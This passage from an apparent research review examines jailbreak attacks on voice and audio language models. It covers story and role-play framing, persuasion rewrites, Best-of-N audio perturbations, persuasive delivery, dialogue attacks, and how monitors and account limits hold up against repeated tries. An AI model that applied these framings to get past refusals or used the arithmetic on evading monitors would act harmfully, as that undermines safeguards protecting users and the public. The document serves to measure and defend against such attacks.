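Adding words before the request helped far more. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to write an opening passage that made refusals less likely, had a synthetic voice read it before each request, and then applied the usual random alterations. After 6,000 tries, this raised the success rate from 59% to 87% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 70% to 94% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Not counting the work of finding the passage, the combined attack needed only 31 tries on Pro and 24 on Flash to match the 6,000-try results of random alterations alone.

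## The view that the words do the work, as in text

In a fourth account of audio jailbreaks, the words matter most. Researchers who hold this view argue that spoken jailbreaks work by persuasion and framing, as typed ones do. They say speech models are vulnerable because each is built around a text model and inherits its weaknesses along with its refusals. If they are right, an attacker needs a good script more than an unusual voice or a tuned waveform. The success of the opening passage that made Best-of-N so much quicker fits this account, because the passage was plain language read out by a synthetic voice.

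### Stories played to a phone

The best-known evidence is *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI offered the voice mode only in its phone app at the time, so the researchers ran the experiment by hand, playing synthetic speech in a quiet room from a laptop about 10 centimetres from the phone. They chose 30 questions, five from each of six categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy. Two of the researchers read each reply and decided whether it answered the question. The study took about 1,000 conversations over ten days.

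They tried each question alone, then with read-aloud prompts, and then inside a short story. The read-aloud prompts were five typed jailbreaks that had worked especially well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories had three parts: a setting, a character for the model to play, and a plot, which was the forbidden question reworded as a statement. One story was framed as a game, one as a film script and one as an imaginary world.

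| Audio played to the phone | Success rate | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 23% | 7 of 30 |
| Read-aloud prompt with the question | 3% | 5 of 150 |
| Story containing the question | 78% | 70 of 90 |

The stories worked best for fraud (93%) and worst for pornography (47%). Shen and colleagues report a rise from 3% to 78%, but the 3% comes from a method that did worse than no method. The rise from 23%, the rate with no method, is a fairer measure and is still large.

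### Why the long prompts failed

The read-aloud prompts averaged 422 words and took 171 seconds to play, while the stories averaged 25 words and took eight seconds. The app sometimes mistook a pause between sentences for the end of the user's turn and replied before the recording reached the forbidden question, so the model never received the question.

Most of the other failures were short refusals, which the app gave even when the researchers attached a jailbreak prompt to a harmless question such as what one plus one makes. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised known jailbreaks, which is plausible because the prompts had circulated publicly. The 3% therefore reflects the app's turn-taking and how well known those five prompts were, and it is poor evidence that a text jailbreak becomes less effective when read aloud.

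The researchers also tested one of the stories with parts removed, again using all 30 questions. The complete story succeeded on 73%. Without the rules that presented the scene as harmless fiction, it succeeded on 53%, without the character on 47%, and with the recast question alone on 30%. They normally played the setting and character first, waited for a reply, and then played the plot. Playing everything at once lowered the rate from 73% to 60%, a difference of four questions. In Chinese, the story again succeeded on 73%, compared with 30% for plain questions. They also tried other literary devices, but mostly on single examples. The one device with a measured effect, foreshadowing, raised the pornography score from two questions in five to three.

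Shen and colleagues probably tested a cascade, although they describe their target as an end-to-end model. Their study appeared two months before OpenAI began releasing GPT-4o's end-to-end voice mode at the end of July 2024, and until then the app used the older cascade. Plain questions in a neutral, a female and a male voice also produced identical success rates in every category, as one would expect if the model received only a transcript. If so, the sound contributed nothing to the 78%, which makes the study cleaner evidence for the power of wording but leaves open whether delivery would have added to it.

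### One story, typed and spoken

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested end-to-end models, aiming to show that delivery matters. They started from DeepInception, a typed jailbreak that places a request inside several layers of story. A text-to-speech system then read the stories in a neutral voice and in five styles drawn from psychological research on persuasion, including authoritative, warm and urgent ones. GPT-4o judged the models' answers.

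The paper's main result is a 98% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Yu and colleagues contrast with text-only baselines. That figure comes from a second test, not from the stories. In this test, a language model reworded each request over 30 rounds and a voice read out each version. A standard voice reached 90%, so the speaking style added about 9 points, and even that gain may partly reflect extra tries. Yu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring style from each round, which seems to require testing several, although they describe the attack budget as equal. The stories alone, on the same AdvBench requests, succeeded 86% of the time when typed and 89% when spoken in the most effective style.

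The paper's results for JailbreakBench, another standard set of harmful requests, make it possible to separate the story from the style. Both models date from 2024:

| Input | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, neutral voice | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Plain request, urgent voice | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Story, typed | 40.0% | 84.0% |
| Story, neutral voice | 47.3% | 88.0% |
| Story, most effective of five styles | 66.7% | 88.3% |

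In a neutral voice, the story raised the success rate by 46 points on GPT-4o and 84 points on Gemini. Urgency without a story added about one point. With the story, the best style added another 19 points on GPT-4o and almost nothing on Gemini. Picking the best of five styles slightly overstates the effect of style. On average across all five styles and all three sets of requests, the success rate was 7 points higher for styled speech than for neutral speech on GPT-4o, and less than a tenth of a point higher on Gemini.

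Yu and colleagues conclude that delivery can be an attack by itself, but their results fit the more modest claim that, on some models, a persuasive voice makes a persuasive script work better. In the prosody study, by contrast, a panicked voice alone got Qwen2-Audio to answer many requests it otherwise refused.

The results for the third model, Qwen2.5-Omni, are harder to interpret. The typed story succeeded on 99% of AdvBench requests and the best spoken style on 85%. The paper gives two figures for the neutral voice, 56% in one place and 80% in another, so style could have added 29 points or 4. The shortfall in speech has little to do with safety, because only 13% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early or repeated itself. A check with human speakers showed the same general pattern as the synthetic voices, but it used only 20 requests, and on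 GPT-4o the typed story and the authoritative reading differed by just one request.

Feng and colleagues tested a wider range of models, comparing attacks on ten open ones. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7% of the time. Jailbreak prompts that stated the request openly succeeded 18% of the time, and prompts that buried it in harmless material 17%. Prompts that set the request in a role-play or a piece of fiction succeeded 38% of the time and took about five seconds to prepare. All of these attacks changed only the words, yet role-play and fiction worked more than twice as often as the other two approaches.

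In the same comparison, varying the delivery succeeded 46% of the time, more than any change of wording, which is the best argument against attributing the attacks' success to wording alone. Some of that lead comes from repetition, because varied delivery had up to 20 tries. The variations also included other languages, which change the words. Neither point eliminates the effect of delivery, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the risk isn't confined to text jailbreaks carried over into speech.

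### Dialogues and longer conversations

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, used a language model to turn each harmful request into a conversation between two people, then gave each speaker a synthetic voice. They paired the recording with a typed question that referred to something in the conversation. In a harmless example, two friends might discuss a cake while the typed question asks how to make the thing they mentioned. The typed question is innocent by itself, so a filter that checks only that question has no reason to block it.

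This succeeded in 54% of tests on GPT-4o, 64% on Gemini 2.5 Pro (a 2025 model) and 96% on Qwen2-Audio. The benchmark's overall figure of 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro also includes tests in which the model only had to judge whether a recording was suitable to play. A wrong answer on those tests is a failure to recognise harmful audio, not a jailbreak.

To find out why the dialogues worked, Yang and colleagues compared three inputs on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A typed harmful instruction succeeded 58% of the time, harmful speech alone 65%, and the dialogue with its typed question 79%. They attribute the increase to combining text and audio, but they don't report testing the dialogue as a typed transcript, so the conversational framing could account for all of it. The 58% is also suspiciously high for a direct request, since Hughes and colleagues reached only 48% on the same model after 7,200 altered typed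 attempts. Yang and colleagues may have used a lenient judge or mild requests.

Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried a simpler method, the flanking attack, in *'Do as I say not as I do'*. It places the forbidden question among harmless spoken ones. The two-step version of VoiceJailbreak instead spread the framing over time, and later work extended this approach much further.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, gave an attacking language model up to ten turns on each of 200 harmful requests, against six models. One strategy began with harmless questions and escalated gradually. Another applied pressure from the start, for instance by claiming authority. The third, PAIR, rewrote a single prompt after each failure and started a fresh conversation every time. Typed direct requests got a fully harmful answer 3% of the time, compared with 28% for gradual escalation, 28%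 for pressure and 75% for PAIR. Part of the increase comes from having ten turns instead of one. The judge also labelled too many answers fully harmful, since human labels confirmed only 58% of those verdicts in a check weighted towards difficult cases.

The choice of words mattered, because changing the model that wrote them changed the results. On a subset of 50 requests, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker raised the success rate of gradual escalation from 25% to 69%. PAIR also worked on recent models, drawing fully harmful answers from Gemini 3 Flash on 67% of requests and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46%.

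Wang and colleagues then kept the first two strategies but changed the channel from turn to turn, presenting the attacker's text as typing, speech, an image or a video. The average success rate fell slightly, to 24% for both strategies. Switching channels never gave a clear gain in 24 comparisons with the typed versions. This is good evidence that a change of channel adds little to a well-planned conversation. It tests speech only partly, because audio was one of several channels and two of the six models didn't accept it. A text-to-speech system also read the words with no attempt at persuasive delivery.

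### What a speech model inherits

If a speech model turns sound into something close to text before it reasons, it should inherit the text model's weaknesses, so any script that jailbreaks the text model should jailbreak the speech model too.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* offers only indirect support, because it tested harmless tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, and none involved a refusal. When Ultravox and a cascade with the same language model both misfiled a story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, so the mistake arose in the language model rather than in transcription. The words of the transcript could also be decoded from the internal activity of speech models, and the models' answers depended on that text. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite unlike its own cascade, however, so speech models vary in how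 much of their behavior they inherit from their language models.

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen and colleagues state this idea as a theorem. "Alignment" here is how closely a model's internal representations of speech match those of text. Developers try to improve this match so that the model understands speech as well as text. The "curse" is that a close match also lets text jailbreaks carry over to speech.

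Take a set of jailbreak prompts, each in a typed and a spoken version. Every prompt puts the model into some internal state *z*, and from that state the model has some probability *f(z)* of giving an unsafe answer. The average of *f(z)* over the typed prompts is the chance of an unsafe answer to text, *P*(text), and the average over the spoken ones is *P*(audio). Let *d* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of states. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Then:

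*| P(audio) − P(text) | ≤ √(d/2)*

Because *f* always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of states. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(*d*/2).

If *d* = 0.02, the two chances differ by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. So if typed prompts get unsafe answers 84% of the time, spoken ones must get them between 74% and 94% of the time. A cascade with perfect transcription has *d* = 0, so the two chances are equal. Once *d* reaches 2, the limit is at least 100 points, and the theorem no longer restricts how much the two chances can differ.

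### Testing the curse

Chen and colleagues measured *d* on two open models for three kinds of text jailbreak. Persuasion prompts rewrite a request using techniques that social scientists have catalogued. AutoDAN-Turbo has a language model build its own library of strategies. ReNeLLM nests the request inside another task, often one that looks like editing code. The scores below, like some in *Sirens' Whisper*, measure from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing the harmful content is. The theorem covers these scores as well as success rates because its proof works for any quantity between 0 and 1.

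| Model | Jailbreak | Estimated *d* | Largest gap allowed | Typed score | Spoken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Persuasion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | Persuasion | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
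| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The persuasion prompts on Qwen2.5-Omni fit the theorem, since their gap of 0.09 is within the 0.10 it allows. On InteractiveOmni, which represents speech and text quite differently, all three jailbreaks were less than half as effective in speech as in text. Chen and colleagues attribute ReNeLLM's drop to its formatting. Brackets, symbols and line breaks carry much of the meaning in a code-like prompt, and a synthetic voice drops them or reads them inconsistently.

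The estimates of *d* are less solid than the theorem. To keep them stable, the researchers first compressed the model's internal states to 15 dimensions. Compression can hide differences between two distributions but can't create any, so the true *d* may be larger than 0.02, and the true limit looser than 10 points. The estimate also doesn't track the size of the gap very well. On Qwen2.5-Omni, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount in speech (0.25 and 0.26), although one's *d* was fifteen times the other's.

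The theorem also doesn't establish that speech is more dangerous than text, because it limits the gap in both directions. Across three jailbreaks and five models, the typed version scored higher in 14 of 15 comparisons. Refusals carry over by the same reasoning as jailbreaks. If a model rarely gives unsafe answers to a set of typed requests and *d* is small, it must also rarely do so when they are spoken. Chen and colleagues found that *d* could be small for plain harmful requests as well. They add that this protection may not extend to tuned perturbations, which can break the close match between speech and text.

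The paper's more practical result is that persuasion prompts read by a synthetic voice outscored attacks designed for audio. They averaged 0.70 across the five models, compared with 0.62 for the dialogue attack, 0.24 for VoiceJailbreak and 0.23 for edited recordings. The budgets weren't equal, since the persuasion method could generate up to 25 prompts per request, while VoiceJailbreak had three stories and the edited recordings had ten edits.

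A second test removes most of that advantage. Chen and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on Qwen3-Omni, over 70 for each method, and played them to four other models. The persuasion prompts averaged 0.71 on those models, compared with 0.27 for VoiceJailbreak and 0.21 for edited recordings. The selection favours requests that had proved easy on one model, but even if every omitted request had scored zero, the persuasion prompts would have averaged about 0.5.

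VoiceJailbreak did especially badly on the newest GPT-4o audio model in the study, a version from June 2025. It scored 0.06, the same as a plain typed request, while persuasion prompts written for each request and read aloud in an ordinary voice scored 0.74. The 0.06 is only roughly comparable with the original 78%, because Shen and colleagues counted answers by hand and tested the phone app. Still, VoiceJailbreak's three published stories seem to have stopped working on GPT-4o within about a year.

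## The view that the danger to deployed products is overstated

On a sceptical reading of the field, researchers have jailbroken speech models, but their success rates are a poor guide to the products people use. Researchers mostly attack a bare model, often allow many tries, and sometimes count an answer as harmful too readily. VoiceJailbreak's stories also seem to have stopped working well within about a year, which fits this view. Some of the evidence comes from developers' own safety reports, and some from attack researchers who warn against taking success rates at face value.

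### OpenAI's tests of its own voice products

In its system card for GPT-4o, a report on the risks it tested for and the safeguards it added, OpenAI found the 2024 model's output almost as safe for spoken requests as for typed ones. In an appendix, which apparently covers a different set of tests, the output was safe for 99% of typed requests and 100% of spoken ones. In the main tests, the model wrongly refused 19% of harmless typed requests and 18% of harmless spoken ones, so it didn't achieve this safety by refusing more in speech.

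OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on a range of voices so that its behaviour wouldn't depend on who was speaking. It compared the model's safety behaviour on three of its own synthetic voices and on 27 English voices from speakers in many countries, and found no variation. This is evidence against the view that safety training doesn't account for the sound of speech, but the test covered only differences between speakers. Roh and colleagues likewise found that accent alone mattered little.

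But these tests used clearly read requests, and nobody tried to get around a refusal. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent users' intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. It also noticed, but gave no figures to show how often, that GPT-4o sometimes behaved less safely when someone interrupted its answer, whether on purpose or by accident. Tests converted from single typed requests would not have revealed this problem.

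The card for GPT-Live, from July 2026, goes further. OpenAI tested the new models on recordings that users had agreed to share, and on synthetic speech written to probe the edges of its policies. These are the safety scores for GPT-Live-1 and the model it replaced in ChatGPT's voice mode, where 1.00 is the best possible:

| Category | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, old model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
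|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The drop in emotional reliance wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its old models handled badly, which exaggerates the large gains elsewhere. If two models are equally safe but fail on different requests, the second will look much safer on a test built from the first one's failures. The new model's own scores are more informative, since 0.97 on deliberately difficult requests is a good result. OpenAI also writes that it transcribed the real recordings before generating responses, so it's unclear whether the models received the sound itself.

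The July card contains no success rate for any jailbreak, no query budget and no benign refusal rate. Red teamers tried audio perturbations, but OpenAI gives no numbers and reports only that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes. OpenAI publishes more about its text models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection. The July scores also don't cover the newest voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, which is now listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. One company's results can't show how Google's or Amazon's assistants would perform.

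### What surrounds the model

Testing an attack on a bare model leaves out most of the product's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional filter on Gemini, and OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live without its outer safeguards to judge the training alone. In the finished product, an attacker also has to get past live checks that can steer a reply or end the call. OpenAI also reviews conversations for abuse and acts against accounts. If someone repeatedly asks about biological or chemical weapons, its monitors can make the service worse for that person.

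Some of these rules are stricter for voice than for text. With GPT-4o, OpenAI blocked requests for erotic or violent speech because it thought such content might be more harmful when spoken. It also ran a classifier on the model's audio output that cut off any voice not on an approved list. That classifier is meant to prevent impersonation, but it wouldn't block a harmful answer in an approved voice.

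A monitor protects well against a persistent attacker only if the company can also limit the number of tries, including tries from new accounts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 5% of tries and a monitor stops 90% of those answers, so that one try in 200 succeeds. An attacker with 600 independent tries would still have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the company closes the account after 20 tries, the chance falls to about 10%, but with ten such accounts it rises to 63%.

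Sceptics can also argue that a jailbroken voice model is of little use to an attacker. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither GPT-Live model, working alone, could plausibly reach the "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Harder questions go to a stronger model with its own safety training, so an attacker who fools only the voice model may get a forbidden answer that is not very useful.

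This argument is weakening as the products improve. The newsletter article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1, at its high reasoning setting, scored 84.2% on *GPQA*, a test of graduate-level science questions, while its predecessor scored 45.3%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, the developer version can also use a third party's model as the second model. A business that picks a weakly trained model loses the protection of OpenAI's own text models.

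### One attack, two success rates

Best-of-N sampling offers the most striking example of how much reported rates can differ. Hughes and colleagues reported a 71% success rate on GPT-4o. When Qian and Li ran their own version of the attack to compare it with their six deliveries, they got 13.2%. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Hughes and colleagues | Qian and Li |
|---|---|---|
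| Version of GPT-4o | Realtime API | audio-preview endpoint |
| Requests | 159 from HarmBench | a mix from AdvBench and HarmBench |
| Tries per request | up to 7,200 | about 7,000 |
| Judge | GPT-4o, with people checking every reply it flagged | at least two of three automatic judges |
| Partial answers | counted if they contained relevant harmful information | counted only with more than 50 tokens of substantive content |

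Qian and Li attribute the gap to their stricter scoring. That is plausible, but they didn't score the same replies under the original rules, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the scoring rather than the requests, the model version or the way they rebuilt the attack. They also report this result only as a percentage, which doesn't match any whole number of successes out of the 95 requests in their main test, because 12 would be 12.6% and 13 would be 13.7%.

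Their result on Qwen2-Audio raises another doubt, because about 7,000 random alterations succeeded on 41% of requests, barely more than the 40% that a panicked voice achieved in a single try. Their version of Best-of-N may have been weaker than the original. Alternatively, their scoring rules may cap the success rate, since even emotional wording and emotional audio together succeeded on only about half the requests. A model might answer many of the others too briefly to count as successes.

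Peng and colleagues reached a 65.4% success rate on another version of GPT-4o's audio model with only 600 tries and a single judge model. So the 13.2% doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that a reported success rate depends on many choices besides the model. Even with the strictest scoring, Best-of-N succeeded about six times as often as one try in a neutral voice, which worked 2.1% of the time.

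### How a judge's mistakes add up

The judge in the earlier *JALMBench* example wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, so it has a 45% chance of recording at least one false success over 600 tries. In a hypothetical test of 100 requests scored by this judge, the model actually gives a harmful answer to 20 requests and never to the other 80.

The judge will wrongly mark about 36 of the 80 safe requests as successes, so the measured success rate will be 56% instead of the true 20%. With one try per request, the same judge's errors would raise the measured rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

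The general formula is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, where *q* is the chance that the judge wrongly flags a harmless reply and *N* is the number of tries. The table gives the chance of a false success on a request that the model always handles safely:

| Judge | 1 try | 20 tries | 600 tries | 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, wrong once in 1,000 replies | 0.1% | 2% | 45% | 99.9% |
| One judge, wrong once in 10,000 replies | 0.01% | 0.2% | 6% | 51% |
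| Two of three must agree, each wrong once in 1,000 | 0.0003% | 0.006% | 0.2% | 2% |

A vote like Qian and Li's can remove most of the problem, but the last row assumes that the judges make unrelated mistakes. In practice, similar classifiers often misread the same replies. If a majority of the judges repeats even a tenth of one judge's errors, the vote is no better than the second row. The formula can also overstate the problem, because a model's refusals tend to resemble each other and a judge that reads one correctly will probably read the next one correctly.

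Judges also miss some harmful answers, but this matters less with many tries, because the judge may catch a later one. Allowing many tries therefore tends to raise measured success rates. The usual human checks are too small to detect this. Qian and Li had three people label 200 replies and found good agreement with the automatic vote. But if a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies, a sample of 200 of them has an 82% chance of containing no such errors.

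This is a serious criticism of benchmarks that combine hundreds of tries with a single automatic judge. It applies much less to the original Best-of-N experiment, because Hughes and colleagues read every flagged reply and threw out those flagged by mistake. Their 71% could still look high to someone who thinks partial answers shouldn't count.

### The cost of an attack

Sceptics also point to the time that attacks take. Feng and colleagues timed theirs on ten open models, including the time to prepare the audio, get the replies and judge them. They conclude that success rates alone can make an attack look more practical than it is. Dividing the time per request by the success rate gives a rough figure for how long each harmful answer takes:

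| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Jailbreak prompt that states the request openly | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Request buried in harmless material | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Role-play or fiction | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Edited recordings, 20 tries | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |
| Varied delivery, 20 tries | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |

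By this measure, role-play is the fastest attack and the two that depend on sound are the slowest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the slower attacks, because they may also get answers to some of the harder questions, while a plain request gets answers only to the easiest. The times would also change on other hardware.

Time is more of an obstacle to making the large numbers of tries used in Best-of-N. Each try with an edited recording took about 2.9 seconds, so 7,200 tries in a row would take almost six hours for one request. Someone limited to a phone app would need far longer. Shen and colleagues had about 1,000 conversations with ChatGPT's app in ten days, and at that pace 7,200 would take 72 days.

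Software removes much of this obstacle. An attacker with developer access can send files directly, and running 100 sessions at once would cut the six hours to about three and a half minutes. The attacker may also need far fewer tries, since a few dozen worked as well as thousands once Hughes and colleagues added their opening passage. The argument is strongest for casual users and attacks carried out by hand, and weak for a person who wants one dangerous answer and can write a script.

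### Old and small targets

Much of the evidence for audio attacks comes from Qwen2-Audio, and Qian and Li's comparison gives an idea of how misleading that could be. They tried five attacks on both Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o, using the same scoring rules and rebuilding the four attacks that other teams had invented:

| Attack | Tries | Qwen2-Audio | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | about 7,000 | 41.0% | 13.2% |
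| *AJailBench* edits | 500 | 33.6% | 10.4% |
| Spoken dialogues | 100 | 37.9% | 11.1% |
| *StyleBreak* | 6 | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| Qian and Li's six deliveries | 6 | 46.3% | 15.8% |

Each attack was about a third as successful on GPT-4o as on Qwen2-Audio. This supports the sceptics, because a reader who took the Qwen2-Audio results as typical would greatly overestimate the risk to a large commercial model of the same year. The difference could come from better safety training, filters on OpenAI's servers, or both. Outside testers can't tell which, because they see only the replies.

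Newer models aren't reliably safe, however, since the typed prompts that Wang and colleagues tested still worked on Gemini 3 Flash for most requests. If wording that works in text also works in speech, a recent release date offers little protection. Because the targets were older models, the safest conclusion is that the old percentages don't apply to current products, for which the percentages are unknown.

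Independent researchers could fill that gap, but few experiments test a finished product. Ling and colleagues built their own cascades, and Feng and colleagues tested only open models. A product's extra safety layers could make it safer than those systems, but live streaming could create weaknesses, such as the interruptions that caused problems for GPT-4o. Without outside tests, sceptics have to rely on developers' results, and for GPT-Live those don't include a jailbreak rate.

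### What real incidents can show

If audio jailbreaks were a serious danger, one might expect to find people harmed by them. The best-known real cases of unwanted voice commands, the Burger King advert and the dollhouse orders, weren't jailbreaks, because neither bypassed a refusal.

Public reports are also a poor way to count jailbreaks. A user who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to tell anyone, and if they later misuse it, an investigator might never learn that a voice assistant was involved. The company is more likely to know. OpenAI says its monitoring lets it measure how common abuse is, but the July card contains no such measurement for GPT-Live. A lack of reported cases could mean that attacks are rare, that they succeed unnoticed or that companies don't publish their numbers. Audio injections should be easier to detect, because the victim may notice a payment or message they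 never asked for.

### Voice agents that take actions

The sceptical case is strongest for an assistant that only talks. The worst it can do is give a harmful answer, which a filter can check and which the attacker might have found elsewhere. GPT‑Live was close to this at launch. It couldn't run code, and it had no broad access to tools except through the models it delegated to. OpenAI promised to reconsider its cybersecurity safeguards before giving it more tools.

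Other voice products already do more. In May 2026, OpenAI promoted its new developer models as a way to build voice apps that take action in real time. The developer version of GPT‑Live can hand tool calls to a second model and work over phone lines. Callers are often strangers to the business that runs the agent. A caller might try to talk a restaurant's agent into cancelling someone else's booking. The conversation would contain no violent or illegal language, so a filter for harmful content would not catch it.

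Preventing this depends on what the business allows the agent to do and whether anyone checks its actions. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI supplies classifiers with its May models but leaves developers responsible for legal compliance and for tracking tool calls. Two products built on the same speech model could therefore carry very different risks, and readers of the model's system card could not tell which product was safer.

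## Do text jailbreaks work better or worse when read aloud?

People have been writing jailbreaks for text chatbots for years, and any text-to-speech system can turn one into a recording. If read-aloud prompts work as well as typed ones, attackers need no audio expertise, and developers who strengthen the text model's refusals also protect the speech model. Researchers have reported results ranging from near-total failure of read-aloud prompts to higher success than with typed ones. They disagree partly because results differ between plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts.

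### Plain requests

For *JALMBench*, Peng and colleagues tested 246 harmful requests on ten open models, a December 2024 version of GPT-4o's audio model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken ones.

Speech raised the rate by only 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points on eight of the twelve models. The rate jumped from 9.6% to 58.9% on LLaMA-Omni and from 12.6% to 41.5% on VITA-1.0. It fell on SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, which Peng and colleagues attribute to poor comprehension. Those two models answered only 3% and 10% of spoken four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. Without LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, the averages would be 18.2% typed and 15.8% spoken, so the overall finding that speech is riskier depends on those two models.

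Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, found a much larger gap. They put 350 harmful questions to five models, with five tries per question, and a safety classifier judged the answers. The spoken questions came with a typed instruction to give detailed steps, so the researchers also tested typed questions with much the same instruction:

| Input | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN 7B | SALMONN 13B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
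|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 19.7% | 21.0% | 32.8% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Typed question and instruction | 44.0% | 28.5% | 63.9% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| Spoken question, typed instruction | 77.2% | 56.7% | 67.3% | 75.3% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 69% is the average for the four open models in the last row. Those models averaged 30% on plain typed questions and 52% when the instruction was added to the typed question. Speaking the question instead of typing it added the remaining 17 points, mostly on the two Qwen models. With no typed instruction, Qwen2-Audio's rate for spoken questions was 25.4%, close to its 21.0% for plain typed ones. Its higher rate came from combining a spoken question with a typed instruction to answer it.

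Adding audio also seems to have made the models less likely to refuse typed questions. Qwen-7B-Chat, the text model Yang and colleagues used as the baseline for both Qwen speech models, gave harmful answers to only 8.1% of the plain typed questions.

More recent results are mixed. *VoxSafeBench* compared matched typed and spoken requests in English and Chinese, and found that leading models refused harmful ones about as often in both forms. The same models often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech. In *RedVox* (2026), speech was the riskiest kind of input, with 10% to 44% of answers unsafe or "controversial", a broader category than most teams count. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants for wearable cameras and found that most models understood safety problems better when the user's question was typed, with Qwen2.5-Omni the only exception. The gap was smaller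 for closed models. This test measured how well models understood a risk rather than whether they refused a request.

### Sound with no words in it

Attaching audio to a typed question can change whether a model refuses, even when the audio contains no speech. Yang and colleagues typed harmful questions and attached 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. On Qwen-Audio, this shifted the attack success rate by up to 33 points compared with typing alone. On the SALMONN models, silence had little effect, but noise raised the success rate. *RedVox* reports a similar effect in open models, including Voxtral, where silence or noise raised the rate by up to 20 points.

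The request was still typed, so neither mishearing nor a persuasive voice can explain this. Yang and colleagues mapped the models' internal activity and found that the added sound moved a question away from the region that typed questions normally occupy. They suggest that refusals are less predictable there. The map is consistent with this, but they didn't test whether the shift caused the harmful answers.

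This also affects the *JALMBench* comparison. Six of its models need audio with every request, so Peng and colleagues attached a second of silence to the typed versions. For those models, including GPT-4o, the "typed" figures may differ from those for an ordinary text chat.

### Eight attacks on twelve models

*JALMBench* contains 11,316 typed prompts and 245,355 recordings, which together last over 1,000 hours. About 60% of the recordings are random variations made for Best-of-N. Four of the attacks began as text jailbreaks, and the other four were designed for audio. These are the average success rates:

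| Attack | Tries per request | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context attack: examples of harmful questions and answers come first | 3 | 15.6% | 42.3% |
| DAN: the model is told to play a character with no rules | 1 | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| DeepInception: the request sits inside layers of story | 1 | 36.8% | 21.8% |
| Persuasion: a language model rewrites the request persuasively | 40 | 86.3% | 90.4% |
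| Spelling: a voice spells out one word missing from a typed request | 1 | – | 45.4% |
| Edited recordings | 18 | – | 54.2% |
| Best-of-N | 600 | – | 88.9% |
| AdvWave, black-box version | up to 30 | – | 96.2% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for audio are generally stronger, but the most successful "audio" attack in the benchmark, the black-box version of AdvWave, changes only the words, which a synthetic voice then reads out. The version that tunes the waveform averaged 81% success on the three open models they tried it on. Persuasion did slightly better than Best-of-N with a fifteenth of the tries.

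The rise for the in-context attack may partly be an artefact of scoring. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen and colleagues) gives an example in which Qwen2-Audio, given a long recording of this kind, answered the question in the attacker's example instead of the real one. Under Peng and colleagues' scoring rules, an answer with clearly prohibited content can count as a success even if it isn't what the user asked for.

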